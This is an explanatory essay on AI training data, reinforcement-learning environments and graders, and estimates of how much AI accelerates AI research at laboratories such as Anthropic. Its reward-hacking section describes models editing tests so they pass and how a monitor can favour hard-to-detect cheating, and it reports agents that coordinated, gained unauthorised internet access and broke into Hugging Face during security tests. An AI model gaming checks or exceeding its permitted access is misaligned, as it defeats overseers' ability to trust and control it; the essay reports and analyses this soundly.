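Frontier laboratories still need observations and experiments to gain new knowledge about the world. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that agents working on AI can quickly test whether a change helps. Progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. A model could therefore write very good training text about programming but add much less to what its successor knows about cells.

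### The remaining supply of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of the stock of human text. It estimated the public stock, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and if training sets doubled every year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion in about four years.

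Good text in any one language is much scarcer. NVIDIA's main English web collection, which it filtered from twelve years of web snapshots, contains 3.36 trillion tokens. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

A data shortage need not stop progress, because better methods can get more out of each page. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most past progress in algorithms did this, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. Having a model rewrite existing text is now one such method. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning. It rewards text that is coherent, covers things the model being trained on it hasn't yet learned, and stays faithful to the source, so the method explicitly depends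 on human writing.

Whether AI "produced" rewritten text depends on what the rewriting adds. NVIDIA counts almost 400 billion tokens of machine translation as synthetic, although people supplied everything in them except the language. In the reservoir example, the model added reasoning to facts that came from people. In a checked solution to a mathematics problem, the model writes nearly everything, though a person may have set the problem. All of these count equally when training text is measured in tokens. By that measure, models may soon write most of the training text for some frontier models, if they don't already.

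Models' share of training data would look very different if measured by spending instead of tokens. Niklaus and colleagues made a dataset of 486 billion tokens with about 14,700 hours of chip time. At an assumed \$3 an hour, that cost about \$44,000, or 9 cents per million tokens. Anthropic's list of data sources in the Stanford CRFM report still includes paid contractors, whose writing must cost far more per token. A laboratory could therefore get most of its tokens from models and still find human text harder to replace.

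## Tasks, graders and feedback for learning by trial

A model can write ordinary training text for cents per million tokens, but reinforcement learning needs different data, namely tasks, graders and settings in which the model being trained can attempt the tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI, call these settings "environments". One of their examples is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The model clicks and types as a customer would, and the grader checks its final answer.

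The model makes its own attempts, so it can find methods that nobody has written down. Laboratories now rely heavily on this kind of training. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* credits post-training with the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because the two share a base model. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a product head at the data company Scale AI as saying in February that reinforcement learning made up over half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

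### Who supplies the score

The first popular chatbots learned from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so the laboratory uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$. It adjusts these numbers until the formula

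$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches the people's choices as closely as possible. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The chatbot then trains to earn high rewards.

People sometimes prefer an answer that is wrong. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who train AI, reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work.

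In AI feedback, a model judges the answers instead. Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, gives the judge a list of principles. People write the principles once, and the judge can apply them to millions of answers. Laboratories also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task. A rubric for a slide presentation might give three points if the revenue chart matches the spreadsheet and two if every slide is easy to read.

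An automatic check needs no judge. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the correct output, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. According to 凤凰网, models improved at software engineering while their other skills lagged partly because they could learn from such checks. But a test suite measures only part of what programmers value. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even when some are better designed.

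### From eight attempts to a changed model

Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It reproduces the bug first in 25% of its attempts and edits the code straight away in the rest. When the laboratory runs eight attempts, the two that reproduce the bug first pass the tests, and the six that edit straight away fail. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.25.

Group-based methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compare each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

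$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58.

The training program then makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model reproduces the fault first. The odds start at 1 to 3, so $z$ is −1.10. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of reproducing the fault first by 0.75 times that increase, and lowers the log-probability of editing straight away by 0.25 times that increase. Averaged over the eight attempts, the update is

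$$\Delta z=\frac{\eta}{8}\left(2\times1.73\times0.75+6\times0.58\times0.25\right)=0.43\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 1, $z$ rises to −0.67, and the model now reproduces the fault first in 34% of attempts. In a real run, the program takes much smaller steps and adjusts the probability of every token through billions of parameters.

The program doesn't identify why the two attempts succeeded. If both had happened to begin with a joke, the same update would have made jokes more likely. Such accidental effects tend to cancel out over thousands of varied tasks, which is one reason laboratories want so many tasks.

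If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% in a group of eight and 27% in a group of 64. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the laboratory may drop the task and move on to harder ones, so it needs a continuing supply of new tasks as its models improve.

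Most tasks cost between \$200 and \$2,000 to buy. Mechanize, a company cited by Barber and Denain, estimates that a laboratory spends about \$2,400 on compute per task during training. A faulty task can therefore waste more money on compute than the laboratory saved by buying it cheaply.

### Tasks and environments that models make

Data companies buy other companies' codebases, including their records of old bugs and how engineers fixed them. ChinaTalk explains that a developer can give a model the code from before a fix and test whether it finds the bug. A model can also make more of these tasks by adding bugs to working code. The new bugs cause tests that used to pass to fail, and the original code shows that a solution exists. Nobody has to write the task or judge the attempt, though people usually wrote the code and the tests.

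Models can also build a copy of a website, fill it with invented listings and draft a rubric for each task, though the results have been uneven. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that suppliers were using AI to produce buggy, useless websites. Coding agents have improved since then, and ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra make an environment for practising making slides instead of buying one.

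Some researchers let a model choose its own curriculum. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a challenger model writes problems and a solver model attempts them, and both learn by reinforcement learning. In R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, the challenger's reward is essentially

$$R=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

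where $p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when they all do, so the challenger learns to write problems that the solver finds hard but not hopeless. R-Zero has no answer key and treats the most common answer as correct.

Over three rounds, R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points, but most of the gain came in the first round. As the problems became harder, the share of answers treated as correct that really were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The challenger can also earn a high reward for a badly worded problem, because bad wording can split the solver's answers.

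A little human data helped. The method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 3 points higher on mathematics with this method than with R-Zero, and matched a system that used 20 times as much human data. Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, instead keeps the answers reliable by having the model invent small programming puzzles and running the code to find the right answer.

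All these models were first pretrained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) removes that step too. A generator searches through possible computer programs for sequences that the learner can almost predict, and neither the generator nor the learner trains on any natural data. During training, the models discovered recognisable mathematical sequences and learned to pick up patterns from context. This early proof of concept might one day lead to unlimited practice at finding patterns, but the method couldn't teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France or a company's expenses policy.

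Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that models might overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. The precedent is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. But the rules of chess automatically determine who won, whereas somebody would have to build a simulated law firm and decide what counts as success in it.

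### What people still supply

凤凰网 describes a former journalist who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI laboratories. Hundreds of people on the project wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told the writers which company's model they were training.

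Mathematicians write problems for models and also correct the models' reasoning. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend who did this work as a student. He gave a model a problem with a single final answer. When its reasoning went wrong, he marked the first faulty line and corrected it, and the model continued from there. It typically needed three or four corrections. If the model solved the problem quickly, he wasn't paid. As models improve, fewer people can write problems hard enough to be paid for.

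Companies also sell records of real work. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, one record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about \$150 to \$440), and a complete record of a workplace task can cost around 10,000 yuan. These records contain knowledge that isn't on the web, such as how a particular company approves an invoice. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell datasets, points out that a record shows one good way to do a job, but it's hard to tell from the record whether a different way would have turned out well or badly. So a model can imitate the record, but a laboratory can't easily use it to grade new attempts.

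Managing experts is harder than finding them. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping quality high while producing more tasks was the main bottleneck, and a researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models. Some clients probably make it harder to keep quality high. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that one client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers.

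In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations once models are better than any human. People might remain useful as judges for longer, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

### Spending on human expertise

Suppliers of human data are growing quickly. Mercor's gross revenue was \$614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or around \$560 million, came from companies that make foundation models. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's revenue then reached an annual rate of \$2 billion, double the rate four months earlier. Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills. Among its competitors,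 Handshake has passed an annual rate of \$1 billion, and Micro1 went from \$100 million to \$500 million in eight months, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia.

Total spending is much less certain. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, cites investors and insiders who roughly estimate it at over \$10 billion a year, apparently for 2025, with about five companies paying most of it. IEEE Spectrum reports that laboratories are investing billions in practice environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on these environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected \$19 billion of research compute in 2026 and conclude that compute will still cost far more.

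However, OpenAI's internal documents forecast that its training-data costs would fall from \$500 million to \$200 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast may predate the current boom and may not cover practice environments. 硅星人Pro reports that model developers have become more careful buyers. They train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers with messy data. Laboratories are also doing more of the work themselves, which would lower suppliers' revenue without reducing the amount of human labour.

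Spending on "human data" is clearly rising, but some of the money now pays for work done by AI. Micro1's profit margins are growing partly because it generates some data automatically, such as descriptions of videos. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include the contractors, who receive more than \$4 million a day, or about \$1.5 billion a year. Mercor had about 400 employees in the summer. Even if they earned \$500,000 a year each, its annual bill for AI would be \$600 million, about 40% of what the contractors receive.

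Rising spending could mean that human judgement is the scarce input and is becoming more valuable as machine work grows plentiful. It could also mean that laboratories are spending heavily for a while on examples that let models take over the judging, so it doesn't show that people will remain necessary. The second explanation would look more likely if laboratories stopped buying new rubrics in fields where they already had many.

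### Scoring well without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A model might find the solution online, or look through a codebase's later versions for the engineers' fix. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

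Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. In 90 it tries to solve the problem, and 18 of those pass. In the other ten it changes the tests so that they always pass. The grader is therefore right about 90 of the 100 attempts. The average score is 0.28, but the honest attempts average only 0.20. Because they score below the group's average, the update makes honest work less likely overall and cheating more likely.

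Graders written by people have faults too. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. OpenAI had concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Some faulty tests reject correct solutions, and a model trained on them could learn to avoid good methods.

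Machine-made tasks can make all of this worse. If one model writes the task, the environment and the grader, the same oversight may appear in all three, and a solver derived from that model may share some of its tendencies. If a model writes 100,000 tasks and 1% have a loophole, the solver can practise cheating on 1,000 of them. When a model grades answers against a rubric, the solver can also learn to use whatever phrases the grader tends to reward.

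Cheating can also spread beyond the practice environment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on security tests. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the tests were scored.

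Developers can close many loopholes by cutting off internet access, deleting later versions of the code and keeping the tests where the model can't edit them. A second person can attempt the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. Developers can also have a strong agent try to cheat before training begins. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

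People can also read a sample of the successful attempts, but small samples miss rare cheating. If 2% of the successes involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 successes has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating. A separate model can read every attempt, but training that penalises only the cheating this model detects will favour cheating that is harder to detect. The best protection is probably a final test on different tasks with different graders, because a trick that works on one grader is less likely to work on another.

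### Where people's judgements are still needed

Fields differ mainly in whether something other than a person can supply a trustworthy score.

| Field | What can supply the score | What still needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Confirming that the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Code with thorough tests | Running the code | Judging the design, and deciding what new software should do |
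| Routine office software | The final state of a simulated application | Supplying each company's own rules |
| Law, design, business writing | A model applying a rubric | Writing the criteria and checking the judge |
| Biology and medicine | Experiments | Much of the laboratory work, and deciding which results matter |

Learning by trial in formal mathematics and well-tested programming could now run almost entirely without human judgement. Routine office work may follow, because a program can check whether an expense report contains the right figures. On present evidence, learning in fields such as law and design could not, because a model judge is only as good as its criteria and the people who check it. In biology, experiments provide an independent score, but they are slow and expensive.

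AI agents can practise much of the engineering in AI research without human graders, because a program can measure whether new code runs faster or a new training recipe lowers a model's loss. People still have to judge choices of research direction, which no program can score.

Laboratories wouldn't need a grader in every field if skills learned from code and mathematics carried over to other fields. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that some do but that there are "fundamental limitations", and one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. Both work for companies that sell training data, so they have an interest in saying that transfer is limited. But the laboratories can measure the transfer themselves, and they are still paying consultants and designers to write rubrics for slides.

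## How much AI speeds up AI development

A laboratory can have AI write most of its code and generate much of its training data without producing better models much sooner. The usual measure of the benefit is uplift, which is how many times more a person or organisation produces with AI than without it. Companies and their critics quote uplift for single tasks, for a researcher's whole output and for a whole laboratory's progress, and the figure usually shrinks at each step.

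Suppose agents make coding ten times faster, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes only 1.8 times as productive. The laboratory gains less than that, since researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Its models gain even less, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those runs larger.

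Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, puts rough numbers on the last two steps:

$$A=U^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},\qquad P=\tfrac23A+\tfrac13$$

Here $U$ is the uplift to researchers, $C$ is the increase in compute for experiments, $A$ is the speed at which methods improve, and $P$ is the speed at which models improve. All four equal 1 without AI. If $U$ is 1.8 and compute stays the same, $A$ is 1.39 and $P$ is 1.26, so making coding ten times faster makes models improve about a quarter faster. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research finds an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would change $P$ to 1.13 or 1.35.

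If AI also chose better experiments, the laboratory would learn more from each hour of chip time and could gain more than this formula predicts.

### Trials and polls

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR ran such a trial with open-source developers in early 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower on average. The models are now several generations old, and many of the developers had little experience with AI, so we can infer almost nothing from the slowdown about current agents. But the trial is a good reason to distrust what people report about their own speed.

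METR kept collecting data on how much AI speeds up developers, and described new results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By then, a randomised trial had become hard to run because, according to Kwa, AI helped so much that developers no longer wanted to work without it. This can bias a trial even when some developers still agree to take part. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI makes five of them four times faster and doesn't help with the others. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will show no speedup at all.

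Laboratories therefore survey their staff. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR objected to the survey's framing, its few answer options and its small sample, which was only 16 people according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which shifts the result by 6 percentage points in a group that small. METR agreed that the risk from the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but it based this on other evidence.

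A different poll in March, about Claude Mythos Preview, produced the widely quoted figure of a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or how long people spent answering it. It proposed a stricter definition, in which a fourfold uplift means that the company would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times faster. By the formula above, that would make models improve about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described the acceleration as well short of a doubling, and estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the observed uplift. That would be an uplift of about 40, whereas by Redwood Research's formula an uplift of 5.3 would be enough.

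Redwood Research itself guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was 1.55, which would make models improve about 1.2 times as fast. It also suspected that well-informed people at Anthropic would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Staff may instead have estimated how long their current work would take without AI. Suppose an engineer spends 39 hours on ordinary work and one hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would take 39 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would take 78 hours, so the engineer could truthfully report a nearly twofold speedup. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of ordinary work, the engineer has done 41 hours' worth of work in 40 hours.

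The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times in October, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these estimates, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

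### What eight times more code implies

In July, Kwa tried to work out uplift from what researchers produced instead of from what they reported. The starting point was Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person per day. If researchers used to spend a fraction $\beta$ of their time coding, and code output has grown by a factor $M$, the simplest production function gives

$$U=M^{\beta}$$

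With $\beta$ at one half, $U$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps with nothing except code.

The simple formula sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, $\sigma$, to exactly 1. For other values, Kwa uses two equations:

$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

where $g$ is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows $g$, but since $M$ is 8, we can solve for both $g$ and $U$.

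| $\sigma$ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers cut their coding time to about a third. To still produce eight times as much code, they must write about 23 times as much per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the bottom row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the eightfold increase. The uplift is nearly the same in both rows.

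Kwa points out that this is partly luck. The effect of $\sigma$ almost disappears when $M$ is near $e^2$, or about 7.4. If staff had written 100 times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.8 with $\sigma=0.5$ and 26 with $\sigma=2$. At the actual value of $M$, the share of time researchers used to spend coding matters much more than $\sigma$. In the simple formula, the uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because most people found it reasonable.

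The calculation also treats every new line of code as being as useful as an old one. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.83 and still applies, Anthropic's useful code has grown about 4.4-fold, and the uplift is around 2.

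Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. The equations also assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because agents have made it fun. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. The calculation is most useful as a check on the polls, because eight times as much code is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 12 unless AI also helps a great deal with everything else.

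### METR's measurement of the whole laboratory

METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured the progress of the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

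The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and $a$ is 0.1. Models with abilities of 150, 165 and 180 would score 50%, 82% and 95%. Each model is 15 points better than the last, but the second gain looks much smaller on the benchmark because the scores are approaching their maximum. The index corrects for this, so METR can draw one straight line through the abilities of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another through those since, and compare the slopes.

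METR found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete, so doubling the slope halves the time this length takes to double.

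The trend depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or its models are less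 tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the estimate may exaggerate progress in messier work. The estimate could also be too low, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effect, and some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

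METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and none of it to faster growth in training compute. The conclusion about compute has much stronger support, and METR is confident in it, because it had Anthropic's records of training compute. Earlier, outsiders could only guess. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that unusually large amounts of compute might explain the jump in ability with Mythos Preview. Training compute has kept growing and still contributes to progress, but it hasn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration.

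The 80% is a rough guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. With compute ruled out, AI is an obvious possible cause, and the interviews and polls are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But better methods, more staff or a new research strategy could also have contributed. METR believes causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Of the 11 researchers it quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic removed from the report, leaving only a note that it was something other than AI.

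The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more specific alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up like this until late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first half of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

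This alternative would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, whose models had sped up earlier. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's staff believe AI is helping them so much more than it did a year ago, but the polls are weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause, so outsiders can't tell how well METR dealt with this objection.

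The timing is also uncertain. dprkay found that the scores fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A company can't count on repeating such a jump. dprkay still thinks METR's figure is about right for the present, but suspects the pace was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR drew on the company's figures for improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, credit given to individual staff, and spending on agents, as well as documents about research that AI did autonomously. The public version leaves out most of the detail. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended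 the removals but agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's before the assessment came out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than 2x. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

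The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles overall progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

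### Whether the estimates fit together

We can compare these estimates using Redwood Research's formula if we assume that AI didn't change the amount of compute available for experiments. For METR's estimate, we have to work backwards from the pace of progress to the uplift researchers would need to produce it. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for a pace of about 1.7, which would require an uplift of about 3.8.

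| Estimate for Anthropic | Researcher uplift | Speed of model progress from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff poll, March | 4 | 1.8 |
| Redwood Research, April | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, July | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| METR, October | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Staff poll, October | 12 | 2.9 |

Anthropic's internal models improved between April and October, so some of the increase could be real, and METR's result doesn't prove that Redwood Research was wrong about the spring. But thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who came up with this formula, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below the October estimate.

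The October poll is harder to reconcile with the measured pace. An uplift of 12 should have made models improve almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. The simplest explanation is that staff overestimated their gains, as the developers did in 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the poll could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If models improve twice as fast without extra training compute, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers need an uplift of four to nine times to do this. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work.

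Most of the difference between 3.8 and 10 comes from the assumptions. Cotra attributes nearly the whole doubling to AI, gives labour slightly less weight than Redwood Research does, and accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. If the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's figure when it includes other companies, and AI caused 80% of it, Redwood Research's formula gives an uplift of only about 2. The plausible range is about 2 to 10, which is too wide to show how much of the labour AI has taken over.

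### What a doubling says about the human input

AI could double the pace of AI development even if, as METR found, it mainly assists people and doesn't yet make highly significant contributions alone. An assistant that finds bugs in minutes and runs experiments overnight can make a researcher several times as productive without being able to replace them.

If Anthropic lost its AI tools, its pace would fall from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, taking METR's 80% figure at face value. If it lost its researchers instead, the most important work would presumably nearly stop, so only the researchers are indispensable so far.

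The other tests of "primary" give a less clear answer. With an uplift of 3.8, removing AI would cut the researchers' output by about three quarters, but removing the researchers would also eliminate nearly all of it. These losses add up to far more than the total because people and agents produce the work together, so uplift alone isn't enough to divide the credit between them.

Uplift also doesn't measure how much of the research AI could do alone. Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI-only teams with teams of humans and AI. A laboratory could do this by giving both teams the same part of its next model to develop and the same compute. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part at Anthropic. A doubling of pace can't confirm this, because better AI assistants for human researchers would have had the same effect.

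## Computing power as the input that takes over from people

If agents could do everything a researcher does, research labour would become very cheap. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level models cost no more to run than today's, and it includes the chips that OpenAI needs for its customers.

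AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than people have now. If a laboratory went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, each would have one ten-thousandth of the chip time for testing ideas. Compute, rather than AI labour, might then replace people as the main factor of production.

### Three uses for the same chips

A company uses research compute to run the agents, test their ideas in experiments, and train the final model it releases. Cleverer research reduces the compute needed for some of these uses more easily than for others.

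Better methods save compute most directly when running agents. If a method halves the computation per token, the same chips can run twice as many agents. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better methods alone cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test by more than two thirds each year.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. But frontier companies usually use the saved compute to train a better model, so the final training run doesn't shrink.

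The computing power needed for experiments is harder to judge. Good researchers can get by with fewer and smaller experiments. But if only a nearly full-size run can show whether an idea works, the experiments have to grow along with the final model, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

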